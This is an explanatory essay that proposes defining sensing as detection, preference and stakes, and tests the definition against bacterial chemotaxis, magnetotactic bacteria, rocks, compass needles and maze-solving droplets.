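# Defining Sensing as Detection, Preference and Stakes

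## The three conditions and how to test for them

Sensing is the capacity of a system to register conditions in its surroundings, or in its own body, and to act on them. Biologists attribute it to animals, plants and single cells, while engineers also attribute it to microphones and thermometers. No agreed rule determines whether a thermostat, a virus or a piece of software senses. The three-part definition proposes one. A system senses only if it can detect a gradient, prefers one direction along it, and has something at stake in which way it moves. A gradient here is a quantity in the surroundings, such as light, warmth or the concentration of sugar, that changes from place to place or over time.

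The definition is functional. It depends on what a system does and on the consequences for that system, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it feels anything. "Only if" makes the three conditions necessary, but for a complete definition, anything that meets all three must also count as sensing.

Philosophers have long disagreed about where sensing begins. In *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, the philosopher Mohan Matthen traces part of this disagreement to Aristotle, who held that plants are alive but cannot sense. Aristotle reasoned that creatures that sense have hunger and thirst, and that these desires drive them to move, so a rooted thing has no use for them. The Jain philosopher Jinabhadra credited plants with all five senses. On Matthen's reading, they disagreed because Aristotle tied sensing to desire, while Jinabhadra seems to have required only sensitivity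 to a stimulus. The three-part definition is closer to Aristotle's view because it requires preference, a behavioural relative of desire, although the preference need not be felt.

### Detection

A system detects a gradient when one of its internal states varies with the gradient and helps cause the system's response. Matthen gives the example of a cook hunting for a bad smell in a kitchen. The cook sniffs, takes a step, sniffs again and goes where the odour is stronger. Activity in the cook's nose rises with the odour and guides the cook's movement.

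A sensor can measure the strength of something only at its own location, so an organism needs another way to find a direction. Matthen describes two. The organism can compare readings at successive places, or it can respond to the local pull of a field and hold its heading more firmly as the field grows stronger, which takes only one reading at a time. Either is enough for detection. Many receptors respond mainly to change. According to *Sensing as non-epistemic*, for example, the skin responds to colder and hotter, not to cold and hot as such.

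Detection requires an internal state that both varies with the gradient and causes the response. For example, a sunbather's skin darkens over a morning, and towards noon the sunbather moves into the shade. Skin colour varies with the sunlight, but heat causes the move. Warming the skin would send the sunbather into the shade, but painting it brown would not. The test for detection is to change the internal state while holding the gradient fixed and see whether the response changes.

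The Venus flytrap illustrates how this would work. Matthen models the plant as a machine with a resting state and an alert state. One touch on a trigger hair puts it on alert, a second touch during the alert snaps the trap shut, and the alert lapses after about twenty seconds. If an experimenter could induce the alert state chemically, with no insect near, the test would be to touch a hair once. If the trap closed, the alert state would be helping to cause the closure. If it still took two touches, the supposed alert state would be a by-product, like the suntan.

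Cutting out the detector is a cruder version of the same test. Charles Darwin found that a root without its tip no longer responds to its surroundings, and Matthen takes this to be Darwin's reason for attributing sensory function to plants. This is good evidence, but cutting off the tip also wounds the root, and the wound might account for some of the change. A response produced by setting the internal state, with the gradient unchanged, is harder to explain in another way.

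### Preference

In the minimal sense used here, a system prefers one side of a gradient if it changes what it does to end up on that side, and does so again after something displaces it. For example, if someone carries a cat from its place by a stove to the cold end of the room, it walks back. If the stove goes out and someone lights a fire at the other end, the cat moves there.

The test for preference is to displace the system or reverse the gradient and see whether it corrects course. The test allows both manipulations because they guard against different mistakes. A cat that comes back after being carried away could be following warmth or returning to a particular rug. Swapping the warm and cold ends shows which it was doing.

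A test for preference has to look at where a system ends up, over enough time and enough trials, because the system may temporarily move away from what it prefers. Suppose a root growing towards richer soil runs into a rock, and every direction open to it now leads to poorer soil. Matthen takes up an argument by the social theorist Jon Elster that a process which accepts only improvements will get stuck at such a local peak, unable to reach a higher one. Real roots do get round rocks, and Matthen offers two explanations. A second gradient, such as pressure against the root, may steer it instead. Or the random circling that Darwin observed in all growing parts may carry the tip through poorer soil until it can grow towards richer soil again. An observer who scored every millimetre of growth would wrongly conclude that the root had lost its preference at the rock.

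The same allowance covers systems that steer badly but still go the right way on average. *Neurobiological emergentism*, a paper on the biological origins of sentience, describes the gut bacterium *E. coli* as reaching more favourable conditions by probability, without choosing its direction, and calls the whole behaviour reflexive. That may be right, but a reflex can still count as preference in the functional sense, which does not require choice.

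On its own, this test is too broad. A ball at the bottom of a bowl would pass, because it rolls back whenever someone pushes it up the side. The detection test is the simpler way to exclude the ball, which has no obvious inner state to tamper with. One could also argue that the ball never changes what it does, since it obeys the same forces throughout, but that could lead to a dispute about what counts as doing something.

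### Stakes

A system has stakes in a gradient when moving one way rather than the other makes it better or worse off by a standard of its own. For example, someone who smells that the milk has turned pours it away, while someone with a heavy cold drinks it and spends the night ill. The illness is bad for the drinker whether or not anyone else judges it to be. If a kitchen scale reads wrongly and the cake fails, the baker is worse off, but the scale is not, or at least not in any way that its readings could have prevented.

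The test for stakes is scrambling, which means breaking the link between a detector and what it detects while leaving everything else alone. An experimenter scrambles one of two similar systems in the same surroundings and checks whether it fares worse by its own standard. A good way to scramble a system is to replace the detector's live output with a recording from another day. Removing the detector would be easier, but it would also change the system's weight, its energy budget and perhaps its health. With a recording, the internal states keep their usual range and rhythm and use as much energy as before, but they no longer match the world. If the scrambled system does worse, the lost match is the likely reason.

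For an organism, the obvious candidate for the standard is staying alive. Viability measures how well or how long a system keeps itself in existence, so it allows comparison across systems. Philosophers disagree about whether a system's standard comes from its present self-maintenance or its history of selection.

The third condition, stakes, rules out some cases that meet the other two. According to *Sensing as non-epistemic*, a receptor can be sensitive to anything that can produce an effect, and there may even have been a mutant organism sensitive to cosmic rays, though this would hardly have helped it survive. Suppose the mutant also swims away from the rays. If tampering with its receptor changes how it swims, and it turns back when displaced, it meets the conditions for detection and preference. But if scrambling the receptor does not affect how long the mutant lives or how much it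 breeds, it fails the stakes condition, so by the three-part definition it does not sense cosmic rays.

A physiologist might well find that verdict perverse, since the receptor would look like a sense organ in every other respect. The best defence of the condition is that if the mutant fares the same whichever way it swims, no swim is a mistake for the mutant, and the receptor has nothing to be good or bad at. The physiologist can answer that a receptor may be inaccurate about cosmic rays whether or not anyone suffers for it. That is true, but accuracy in this sense is a relation between a reading and a quantity, so a laboratory counter can be accurate or inaccurate in the same way.

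### Weaker definitions and near relatives

Engineers require only that relation. IEEE's *Sensing*, a reference page from the professional body for electrical engineers, defines sensing as a process that detects a physical, chemical or biological quantity and converts it into a signal that people or machines can measure, process or transmit. By this definition, a thermistor, a component whose resistance changes with temperature, senses once it is connected to a circuit. The thermistor doesn't need to respond in any way of its own, and the signal serves someone else's purposes. An engineer can therefore test the conversion at a bench without first deciding whose good is at stake, which is an advantage. But the definition also puts a bacterium that swims towards sugar in the same class as a probe that logs sugar concentration, and the three-part definition exists largely to separate them.

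Dodig-Crnkovic (2025), in *Sensing, Feeling, and Origins of Cognition*, likewise equates sensing with detection, and her example is a bacterium detecting a glucose gradient through receptors in its membrane. She uses "feeling" for what the three-part definition adds to detection, the ability to register conditions as more or less favourable. She argues that a system that sensed without feeling would process information with no basis for selecting or preferring anything. She and a defender of the three-part definition could therefore agree on every fact about the bacterium but differ over which word covers the evaluative part.

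The word "feeling" suggests experience, though, so Dodig-Crnkovic has to add that she is not attributing phenomenal consciousness to single cells. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* uses a stronger word, "sentience", which it defines as the capacity for valenced responses, meaning responses that distinguish good from bad. It describes these responses as "meaningful experiences of preference" and attributes the basic form of sentience to bacteria that avoid toxins. Saying that an organism has preferences in the functional sense does not imply that it has experiences.

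The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Feeling vs. Moving*, would blame much of the trouble on the word "sense", which in English covers both felt sensing and the unfelt kind found in a thermostat or in a retinal cone cell kept alive in a dish. He adds that, as far as anyone knows, plants that turn towards light or water also sense without feeling. He recommends saying "feeling" wherever feeling is meant and dropping the ambiguous vocabulary. The three-part definition instead keeps the word "sense" and defines it by function, so passing all three tests would not show whether a system feels anything, which is Harnad's question.

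Some biologists already use the word in this functional way. Damasio and Damasio (2024) write in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* that organisms without nervous systems rely on covert sensing and covert responding, while feeling belongs to organisms that have nervous systems. They connect even covert sensing to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's chemistry within the limits of life. This connection involves something like stakes without requiring experience.

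Two published definitions come closer still. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* quotes one from the cognitive scientists Bourgine and Stewart, who call a system cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a specific way that satisfies a viability constraint. This is roughly detection plus stakes. But it is a definition of cognition, and it includes the phrase "sensory inputs" without explaining it, so using it to define sensing would be circular.

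Matthen's definition is the closest to the three-part definition. He defines sensing as a capacity to be in states that depend on distinct receiving and transducing organs, covary with circumstances, and each have the biological function of triggering the organism's normal response to the circumstance in question. The covariation and triggering correspond to detection, and the biological function corresponds at least partly to stakes. Matthen also distinguishes sensing from perceiving, which requires a creature to sense a thing as distinct from itself. A plant can sense gravity without representing it as something outside itself, and the three-part definition doesn't require such representation either.

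Matthen's version has no preference condition. The response may be sweating, hunger or, in colour vision, a change in what the organism is inclined to believe. Colour vision poses a problem for the three-part definition. A person glancing at a blue wall detects its colour, but has no tendency to move towards bluer or greener walls and gains or loses nothing either way. If all three conditions must hold for the same gradient, the glance is not a case of sensing, which is hard to accept. Applying the conditions to the whole system instead would make all its detectors count, including those for colour, but it would also count the mutant's detection of cosmic rays as sensing. The three tests apply to one gradient at a time, so they follow the strict reading, even though it excludes the glance at the wall.

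### What the wording leaves open

The preference test leaves open whose preference it has detected. *ball gravity has a downhill preference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a ball rolling down a hill and treats the ball, the hill and gravity as separate objects. On this view, the ball's roundness alone gives it a preference only for certain mechanical interactions, such as rolling, and the downhill preference belongs to the ball and gravity together. Similarly, natural selection moves a population up a gradient of fitness, and Matthen is willing to call this a tropism, a directional response to a directional stimulus, although no single organism moves up the gradient. The question of whose preference it is becomes pressing for machines, because a device that corrects its course towards a goal passes the test whether the goal is its own or its designer's.

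It is also unclear whether the stake must be present now or can lie in the system's history. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. Beside a lit road, the same habit takes them inland, where many die. If their eyes were scrambled on the lit beach, some would reach the water by luck, so they could do better than intact hatchlings. The direction of travel matters a great deal to a hatchling, as the definition requires, yet the test gives the opposite of the expected result. The hatchling senses light on both beaches if its ancestors' stakes count, but only on the dark beach if the benefit must be present.

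The preference test also depends on what "moves" means. Aristotle denied that plants sense because they stay in place. But Matthen recounts that in 1779 the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet reported that a potted plant laid on its side bends back to the vertical as it grows. The plant corrects a displacement, which satisfies the preference test if growth counts as movement. A shivering mammal is a harder case because it neither travels nor grows, and changes only a regulated state, its temperature. A narrow reading of "moves" excludes both cases, but a reading broad enough to include them also includes many household devices.

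The last open question is whether sensing comes in degrees. All three tests give graded results, since they measure how far the response shifts, how reliably the system returns, and how much worse it fares when scrambled. Harnad's claim that the capacity to feel is all-or-none does not carry over to sensing defined as a function. The enactive school, which explains mind through the self-maintenance of living things, offers a more useful distinction. *An enactive account of placebo effects* contrasts autopoiesis with adaptivity. Autopoiesis is all-or-none, because an organism's processes either sustain it as an entity distinct from its environment or do not. Adaptivity, the organism's capacity to regulate its relation to the environment in ways that help it last, can be better or worse. The stakes condition may divide the same way, so that a system either has a standard of its own or lacks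 one, while its detectors serve that standard well, poorly or hardly at all.

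## A bacterium swimming towards food

*Escherichia coli*, a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two micrometres long, swims towards sugars and amino acids and away from many poisons. Biologists call this chemotaxis, and they understand its mechanism better than they understand almost any other behaviour. Few of them would accept a definition of sensing that excluded it. The bacterium meets the first two conditions, detection and preference, fairly easily, but it meets the third, stakes, less clearly.

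### From receptor to flagellum

The cell swims with several flagella, long helical filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the filaments push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When the motors switch to clockwise, the cell briefly tumbles in place, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. The cell cannot steer during a run and can only hasten or delay the next tumble.

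The timing depends on receptors, proteins that span the cell membrane. *Deciphering Bacterial Chemorepulsion* lists five kinds in *E. coli*, named Tar, Tsr, Tap, Trg and Aer, and Pamela Lyon's *The cognitive cell* puts the total at more than 10,000 receptors per cell. Biologists are still finding chemicals that act on these receptors. *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides* (Shah, Xu and Sourjik, 2025) added a new class, made up of building blocks of DNA.

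The receptors control an enzyme inside the cell called CheA. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely. When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY then carries phosphate, so the motors keep turning counter-clockwise and the run lasts longer.

Without methylation, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble. In the seconds after an attractant binds, an enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and CheA returns to its usual activity even though the attractant is still there. *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell* explains that the tags stiffen the receptor, so it takes more attractant to produce the same response. If the attractant level then falls, the receptors have too many tags for the new level. CheA becomes more active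 than usual and the cell tumbles sooner, until another enzyme removes the extra tags.

The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the attractant concentration a few seconds ago, while the amount of attractant bound to the receptors reflects the concentration now. CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two, so the cell can detect that the concentration is rising even though it has no sense of direction.

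### A drift worked out in numbers

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells in three dimensions. *Chemotaxis 1*, a set of Lecuit's lecture slides from the Collège de France, reproduces their results. One normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres per second. In uniform surroundings, a run was as likely to end at one moment as at the next, so short runs were the most common.

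Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and half its runs point up a sugar gradient. Runs up the gradient last 1.2 seconds on average, runs down it last 1.0 seconds, and each tumble lasts 0.1 seconds. These durations are invented but realistic. An average run up the gradient covers 24 micrometres and an average run down covers 20, so each pair of runs gains 4 micrometres and, with two tumbles, takes 2.4 seconds. In a minute the cell completes 25 pairs, swimming 1,100 micrometres in all and gaining 100 micrometres, or about fifty body lengths. In open water, where most runs point partly across the gradient, the same bias would give about half that gain.

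Chance can easily hide the drift. Run lengths vary so much that after one minute the cell would typically be about 220 micrometres from the average position. But the drift grows in proportion to time, while the scatter grows only with the square root of time. After about five minutes both are close to 500 micrometres, and after that the drift is larger. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, similarly remark that chemotaxis in real bacteria is hard to recognise from the path of a single cell and shows clearly only in a population.

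### Why the cell compares over time

Some larger cells, such as white blood cells, compare the concentration at their two ends. The ends of *E. coli* are too close together for this to work well. If the concentration of sugar rises by 0.1 per cent per micrometre, it differs by 0.2 per cent between the two ends of the cell, but by 2 per cent between the start and finish of a one-second run.

The size of the difference matters because molecules reach the cell at random, and any count of them is uncertain. In 1977 Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell worked out how uncertain. For a cell of radius *a* that measures a concentration *c* for a time *T*, the fractional error is roughly

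1/√(*DacT*),

where *D* is the diffusion coefficient of the molecule, a measure of how fast it spreads. For glucose, *D* is about 600 square micrometres per second. At a concentration of 0.4 micromolar, near the lowest that attracts *E. coli* in the laboratory, a cubic micrometre of water holds about 240 glucose molecules. A cell with a radius of one micrometre that measures for one second would then have an error of about 0.26 per cent. That is enough to swamp the difference between its two ends, but well below the change over a run.

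*Bayesian gradient sensing in the presence of rotational diffusion* (Novak and Friedrich, 2020) gives the corresponding rule for a cell that does compare concentrations across its body. The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the measuring time and to the square of the cell's radius. Other things equal, a cell ten times as wide could get an equally good reading in a hundredth of the time.

Collisions with water molecules keep turning a small cell, which limits how far it can make up for its size by measuring for longer. This process is called rotational diffusion, and LibreTexts' *Chemotaxis* describes the cell as unable to swim straight for more than a few seconds. Berg and Brown calculated that a sphere two micrometres across, in their rather viscous medium, would typically turn 29 degrees in one second. Because the angle grows with the square root of time, it reaches 58 degrees after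 four seconds and 87 after nine. By then the cell is heading almost at right angles to its earlier course, so its older readings are of little use for judging the new one.

A cell's memory can therefore be too long as well as too short. According to Novak and Friedrich, the best averaging time for a cell that compares over time is inversely proportional to its rate of rotational diffusion, so a cell that turns twice as fast should average for half as long. Their simulated cell, which compares across its body, estimated the gradient very inaccurately when it did not account for its own turning.

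Memory also requires energy. Bo, Del Giudice and Celani (2014), in *Thermodynamic limits to information harvesting by sensory systems*, analysed a simplified cell in which receptors act on a pool of proteins such as CheY. They proved that the entropy this process generates limits how much information the pool can retain about the receptors' past states. At thermodynamic equilibrium, the process generates no entropy, and the pool retains no information about those states beyond what the receptors' present state already provides. A living cell burns fuel to stay out of equilibrium, so it uses energy to keep a record of the past whether or not the record leads it to food.

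### Detection and preference

Geneticists can run the detection test by changing the amount of CheY in the cell. Cells without CheY hardly ever tumble, and cells that make a large excess tumble much more often, even though nothing outside them has changed. The amount of CheY carrying phosphate also varies with the attractant, so *E. coli* passes the test. Magnetic bacteria fail it, because the Earth's field turns them as it turns a compass needle.

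The biochemist Julius Adler devised what is in effect a test for preference. He filled a thin glass tube with a solution of an attractant, pushed it into a drop of liquid full of bacteria, and waited an hour. He then washed the outside of the tube and counted the bacteria inside by letting them grow into colonies. About 3,000 bacteria entered when the tube held no attractant, and about 187,000 more entered when it held glucose at the most effective concentration. The experimenter decides where the tube goes, so the bacteria cannot simply have been returning to a favourite spot.

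A bacterium doesn't always prefer the side with more of the chemical. *Deciphering Bacterial Chemorepulsion* reports that *E. coli* swims towards low concentrations of protocatechuic acid and away from high ones, which inhibit its growth. It presumably settles at some level in between. The same cell may therefore swim up the gradient from one starting point and down it from another, so "prefers one direction along it" has to mean one direction from the system's current position.

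A moving source complicates the test further. AZoLifeSciences' *How Microbes Use Opposing Signals To Catch Moving Nutrients* (2026) describes a simulation in which a microbe that swims like *E. coli* pursues a sinking food particle. The particle releases a fast-spreading attractant and a slow-spreading repellent, and responding to both can help the microbe keep up. An observer who measured only the repellent would see the microbe avoiding a chemical that comes from its food, and might conclude that it preferred to stay away from the particle.

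### Attraction without benefit

In a 1969 paper, which Lecuit reproduces, Adler found that bacteria are attracted to some chemicals that don't feed them and are not attracted to some that do. He was testing an assumption many biologists once held, that bacteria respond to the energy they get from a chemical. If they did, preference and stakes would go together, because whatever attracted bacteria would also feed them.

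*E. coli* could live on glycerol or pyruvate as its only source of carbon and energy, but it did not respond to either in Adler's tubes. Pyruvate is one of the first things the cell makes from serine, an amino acid that strongly attracts it. If the cell were responding to the energy in serine, pyruvate should have attracted it too.

Adler also found that bacteria swim towards some chemicals that do not nourish them. He tested two mutant strains that could not use the sugar galactose. One had a fault in each of the three genes for the enzymes that process it, and the other lacked all three genes. Both still swam strongly towards galactose. He concluded that "extensive metabolism of the attractants is not required, or sufficient, for chemotaxis".

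If we scrambled the receptors of one of these mutants, in water where only galactose varies from place to place, the cell would stop swimming towards the galactose. It would still live as long and divide as often as before, because galactose is no use to it. The mutant therefore fails the test for stakes, while its normal parent passes in the same water. The two cells have the same receptors and motors, and their results differ only because of enzymes that play no part in swimming.

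Later work has weakened half of Adler's case. In *Glycerol elicits energy taxis of Escherichia coli and Salmonella typhimurium*, Zhulin, Rowsell and colleagues (1997) found that glycerol does attract *E. coli*, from a concentration of about one micromolar. The cells had to metabolise the glycerol to respond, and the response coincided with a rise in the voltage across the cell membrane. When the experimenters supplied lactate, which kept energy production going without glycerol, the response to glycerol disappeared. So *E. coli* has a second way of finding food, energy taxis, which depends on what the food does for the cell. But this doesn't change Adler's result with the galactose mutants, which is harder to reconcile with the stakes condition.

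### Swimming driven by metabolism

In other species, metabolism has a larger role. Egbert and colleagues cite work on the bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* showing that blocking the metabolism of one attractant ends the cell's attraction to that chemical only. Chemicals that resemble an attractant but that the cell cannot metabolise do not attract it.

They built a computer model of the simplest cell that could behave this way. The simulated cell takes in two resources, one for energy and one for material, and turns them into a catalyst that speeds up its own production. The catalyst breaks down steadily, so it lasts only while the resources do. This loop represents a metabolism. The cell has no receptors, and its chance of tumbling rises with the amount of catalyst inside it. A well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a hungry one tumbles only occasionally and wanders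 until it reaches food.

The modellers spread a hundred such cells evenly over a square, and the cells gathered around the food. When the modellers supplied a second food everywhere, the cells no longer gathered because they were already well fed. When the modellers added a chemical that made one of two foods unusable, the cells left that food and kept gathering at the other. A patch of poison drove cells away, although they had no part dedicated to detecting it. With two resources and a poison present, the cells gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well enough, which was not where either resource peaked.

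A cell of this kind could not end up like the galactose mutant, because the quantity that controls its swimming also keeps the cell alive. If a food stops nourishing it, that food also stops attracting it. This also makes the scrambling test hard to run. The detector is the metabolism itself, so replacing all of its output would kill the cell. An experimenter could safely cut only the link between the catalyst and the motor.

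The model is a proof of concept. Its designers chose the reaction rates by hand, swimming uses none of the cells' energy, and the food never runs out. Metabolism is also an imperfect guide, because a cell would stay near food containing a slow poison until the damage was done. Egbert's 2013 follow-up, *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared metabolism-based and receptor-driven swimming and found situations in which each fails, which is some reason for a cell to have both. *E. coli* may also have a version of the simpler, metabolism-based mechanism. Egbert and colleagues point to fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism that acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbles more likely, though in 2010 nobody had tested whether it guides the cell.

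### Value or reflex

Lyon and Kuchling (2021), in *Valuing what happens*, would describe most of this as evaluation. Their subject is valence, the positive or negative value that something has for an organism, and they do not require valence to be conscious. Research on emotion usually starts from humans, and they say it has barely looked at simple animals, let alone organisms without neurons. They start from the needs of any living thing. An organism that could not tell advantage from harm would soon die, so some capacity to do so should be present in all living things, including bacteria.

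One objection is that this invites talk of feeling. The psychologist Eliza Bliss-Moreau wrote that bacteria use signals about "affective value" to guide their behaviour. *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, a commentary on her article, replies that the neuroscientist she cites, Joseph LeDoux, hardly supports her. LeDoux traces survival circuits back to bacteria, but he advises against attributing felt states to non-human organisms. *Consciousness at sea* reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also thinks bacteria evaluate without feeling, and that he thinks feeling arrives with the ability to learn which of one's own actions have good effects. Lyon and Kuchling can accept all this because their claim is about function.

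A sceptic can also object that "value" explains nothing and only makes a reflex sound more sophisticated. Once a biochemist has described CheA, CheY and the methyl groups, saying that the cell values sugar adds little.

We can settle this by asking whether knowing what a cell values ever lets us predict something that a description of its reflex does not. For the simulated cells, it does. Someone who knew only that they stay where their metabolism runs well could predict that they would leave a patch of poison that no cell had met before. The same reasoning wrongly predicts that the galactose mutant will be indifferent to galactose, which has no value for it but which it swims towards anyway. On this evidence, the sceptic is largely right about receptor-driven chemotaxis but wrong about energy taxis.

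Receptors can be matched to what is useful even when their signals bypass metabolism. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* tested one receptor of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* with fifteen closely related compounds, of which the bacterium can grow on only one. The receptor bound that compound more tightly than it bound the others on average, with a dissociation constant of 7.2 micromolar against a mean of 63. The receptor responds best to the compound the cell can use as food, although the cell does not work out the compound's value each time.

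### Whether every movement needs a stake

If sensing required every movement to make the cell better or worse off, *E. coli* would not sense anything. In the worked example, half of its runs go the wrong way, and each of those sets it back about 20 micrometres, too little to measurably affect its survival. The stake must therefore come from the cell's steering over enough runs for the drift to show. It also depends on the surroundings. In a well-stirred flask, no place is better than another, so a cell with scrambled steering would lose nothing, but it would be odd to say that stirring the flask stops an intact cell from sensing.

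The galactose mutant raises a different problem, because it never benefits from swimming towards galactose, however many runs it makes. Judged on that gradient alone, it does not sense galactose under this definition. *An enactive account of placebo effects* notes that enactivists often use a bacterium in a sugar gradient to illustrate how parts of an organism's surroundings come to matter to its viability. The mutant does not fit this illustration, because galactose still attracts it but no longer affects its viability.

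The definition could count the mutant as sensing galactose, without counting all detection as sensing, if the stakes condition applied to a detector across the range of things it responds to. The protein that picks up galactose outside the cell also binds glucose, which the mutant can still eat. If an experimenter scrambled that protein's signal in water containing patches of both sugars, the mutant would probably find less glucose and grow more slowly. The detector would therefore meet the condition even though galactose is useless to the mutant. The organism with a useless receptor for cosmic rays would still fail. Someone glancing at a blue wall would meet the condition, because people use the same colour vision to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

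This reading makes the test harder to run, because the experimenter has to decide what counts as a single detector and which surroundings make a fair trial. It also excludes a mutant that has also lost the ability to use glucose and anything else the protein binds. That mutant would swim towards sugar exactly as its parent does, but the only remaining stake would be its ancestors'.

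## Rocks, compass needles and droplets that follow a gradient

A rock that comes loose on a hillside also follows a gradient, in this case one of height, as it moves downhill. Like the ball in a bowl, it passes the tests of displacement and reversal.

The rock fails the test for detection, however. Some of its internal states vary with the slope and others affect the motion, but none does both. The stresses inside it shift slightly as the ground tilts, but squeezing the rock to produce the same stresses would not make it roll across level ground. The arrangement of its mass does affect how it rolls. On a ten-degree slope, a solid ball that rolls without slipping accelerates at about 1.2 metres per second squared, and a thin hollow shell at about 1.0. But the mass has the same arrangement on every slope, so it can't indicate how steep the ground is. Gravity moves the rock directly, rather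 than through an internal state that varies with the slope.

The rock also does nothing to get round an obstacle. If it rolls against a tree, it stays there, even when moving a few centimetres to the left would let it carry on. William James drew the same contrast in 1890. Iron filings attracted to a magnet press against a card placed in between, while Romeo finds a way over a wall that separates him from Juliet.

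### Why "it prefers the valley" is empty

A theorist can fit almost any preferences to a rock. We can say that the rock prefers the valley but has no means of getting past trees, that it has no preferences, or that it is indifferent between all options. Indifference would give it complete preferences, because in decision theory an agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The rock's behaviour doesn't favour any of these descriptions over the others.

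If we say that a rock prefers to go wherever forces push it, nothing the rock does could count against the claim. The claim also doesn't help us predict where the rock will stop, because we still have to work out the forces. By contrast, for the simulated bacteria that steered by their metabolism, knowing what they valued was enough to predict that they would leave an unfamiliar poison. Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, also see no explanatory value in describing a rock as desiring to roll downhill, though they think that explaining a bird may require talk of desiring food and perceiving danger.

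### Needles and magnetic bacteria

A compass needle is a slightly harder case. A magnetic field of strength *B* exerts a torque of *mB* sin θ on a needle, where *m* is the strength of the needle's magnetism and θ is the angle between needle and field, so the needle swings back whenever someone turns it aside. Changing the inside of the needle also changes its response, because a needle remagnetised with its poles swapped will point south. But the needle's magnetism stays the same whichever way the field points, so, like the rock's mass, it affects the response without varying with the surroundings.

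This reason for exclusion does not apply to soft iron. A soft iron rod has almost no magnetism of its own until a field magnetises it, and a stronger field magnetises it more. This induced magnetism makes the rod line up with the field. Above about 770 °C, iron can no longer be strongly magnetised, so a rod heated past that point almost stops responding, even though the field has not changed. The rod therefore has an internal state that varies with the field and helps cause the response, so it detects the field according to the wording of the detection condition.

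Hardly anyone would accept that. One possible fix is to ask where the energy for the response comes from. The field supplies the energy that turns the rod, whereas sugar molecules only change the timing of a bacterium's motors, which run on the cell's own energy.

Magnetotactic bacteria combine the two. *Escape motility of multicellular magnetotactic prokaryotes* recounts how Richard Blakemore traced their magnetic sensitivity in 1975 to chains of tiny magnetic crystals inside the cell, and came to see the bacteria as "swimming compass needles". *A Comparison of Methods to Measure the Magnetic Moment of Magnetotactic Bacteria* explains that the chain is fixed in place, so a field that turns the crystals turns the whole cell. The flagella then drive the cell along the field line. In *Long-term observation of Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense in a microfluidic channel*, cells in a rotating field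 kept turning after they had stopped swimming. The field would turn a dead cell in the same way.

Passive alignment is not detection, even in a living cell. One could argue that the cell's orientation is the internal state, since it varies with the field and determines where the cell goes, but orientation is a relation between the whole cell and the field, and a dead cell has it too. The living cell differs in that it propels itself, and adding a propeller to a compass needle would not give it a detector.

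The cell does detect oxygen, however. Most of these bacteria need water with little or no oxygen, which usually lies deeper down. Away from the equator, the Earth's field lines slope into the ground, so an aligned cell can look for that water along one line instead of in three dimensions. *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* describes an "axial" type that compares oxygen levels as it swims and reverses direction when the trend is wrong. Reversing the field does not change where these cells gather. A "polar" type swims in a set direction relative to the field until oxygen crosses a threshold.

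Alignment can matter a good deal to the cell even though it isn't detection. In *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026) grew *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense* for about ten generations in a field that pointed either along or against the oxygen gradient, producing mostly north-seeking or mostly south-seeking populations. They then put the cells in glass capillaries, where they gather in a band a few millimetres below the surface. In a field that suited the other population, the band's peak density was 70 to 75 per cent lower. Mutants without magnetic crystals formed equally dense bands in either field, so the crystals must account for the difference. Band density is only a proxy for how well the cells fare, but the result suggests that a system can have a stake in its alignment without detecting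 what aligns it.

Some researchers think that magnetotactic bacteria also detect the field. A receptor protein called Amb0994 may register the angle between the cell and the field. *Efficient Genome Editing of Magnetospirillum magneticum AMB-1 by CRISPR-Cas9 System* found that cells without the gene for this protein made tighter and quicker U-turns after the experimenters reversed the field. This fits the idea, though the deletion might also have changed how the cells swim in general. *A magnetotactic bacterium capable of magnetic sensing* (2025) reports that cells swim faster in a field of natural strength than with the field cancelled, and that disrupting the filament that holds the crystals alters this difference. The paper proposes that the field strains the filament and the strain acts as a signal. If this is right, the strain is an internal state that changes how hard the cell's motors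 work. The cell then detects the field's strength, while the field passively sets the cell's direction.

### Droplets in mazes

Active materials are synthetic materials that propel themselves, and some can get round obstacles that would stop a rock. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) placed an oil droplet at one end of a maze and a source of acid at the other, and the droplet took the shortest path to the acid. According to the chemistry blog post *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010), the channels were a millimetre wide and held an alkaline solution, the acid had soaked into a lump of gel, and the oil also contained a weak acid. Differences in acidity around the droplet created flows that carried it along. Neatorama's *Humans and rats can traverse a maze* (2010) reports that the trip took about a minute and shows a droplet that went off course twice and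 corrected itself.

The droplet's success depends more on the acid than on the droplet itself. Reynolds (2010), in *Maze-solving by chemotaxis*, found in simulations that following a chemical gradient takes a body to the source by the shortest route, whatever the layout of the maze. Diffusion helps to explain this. Acid can't pass through the walls, so next to a wall its concentration changes only along the wall. Diffusion also doesn't create a false peak away from the source, because any spot more acidic than its surroundings loses acid to them. The gradient leads the droplet through the maze much as a floor that sloped down towards the exit in every corridor would lead a rock.

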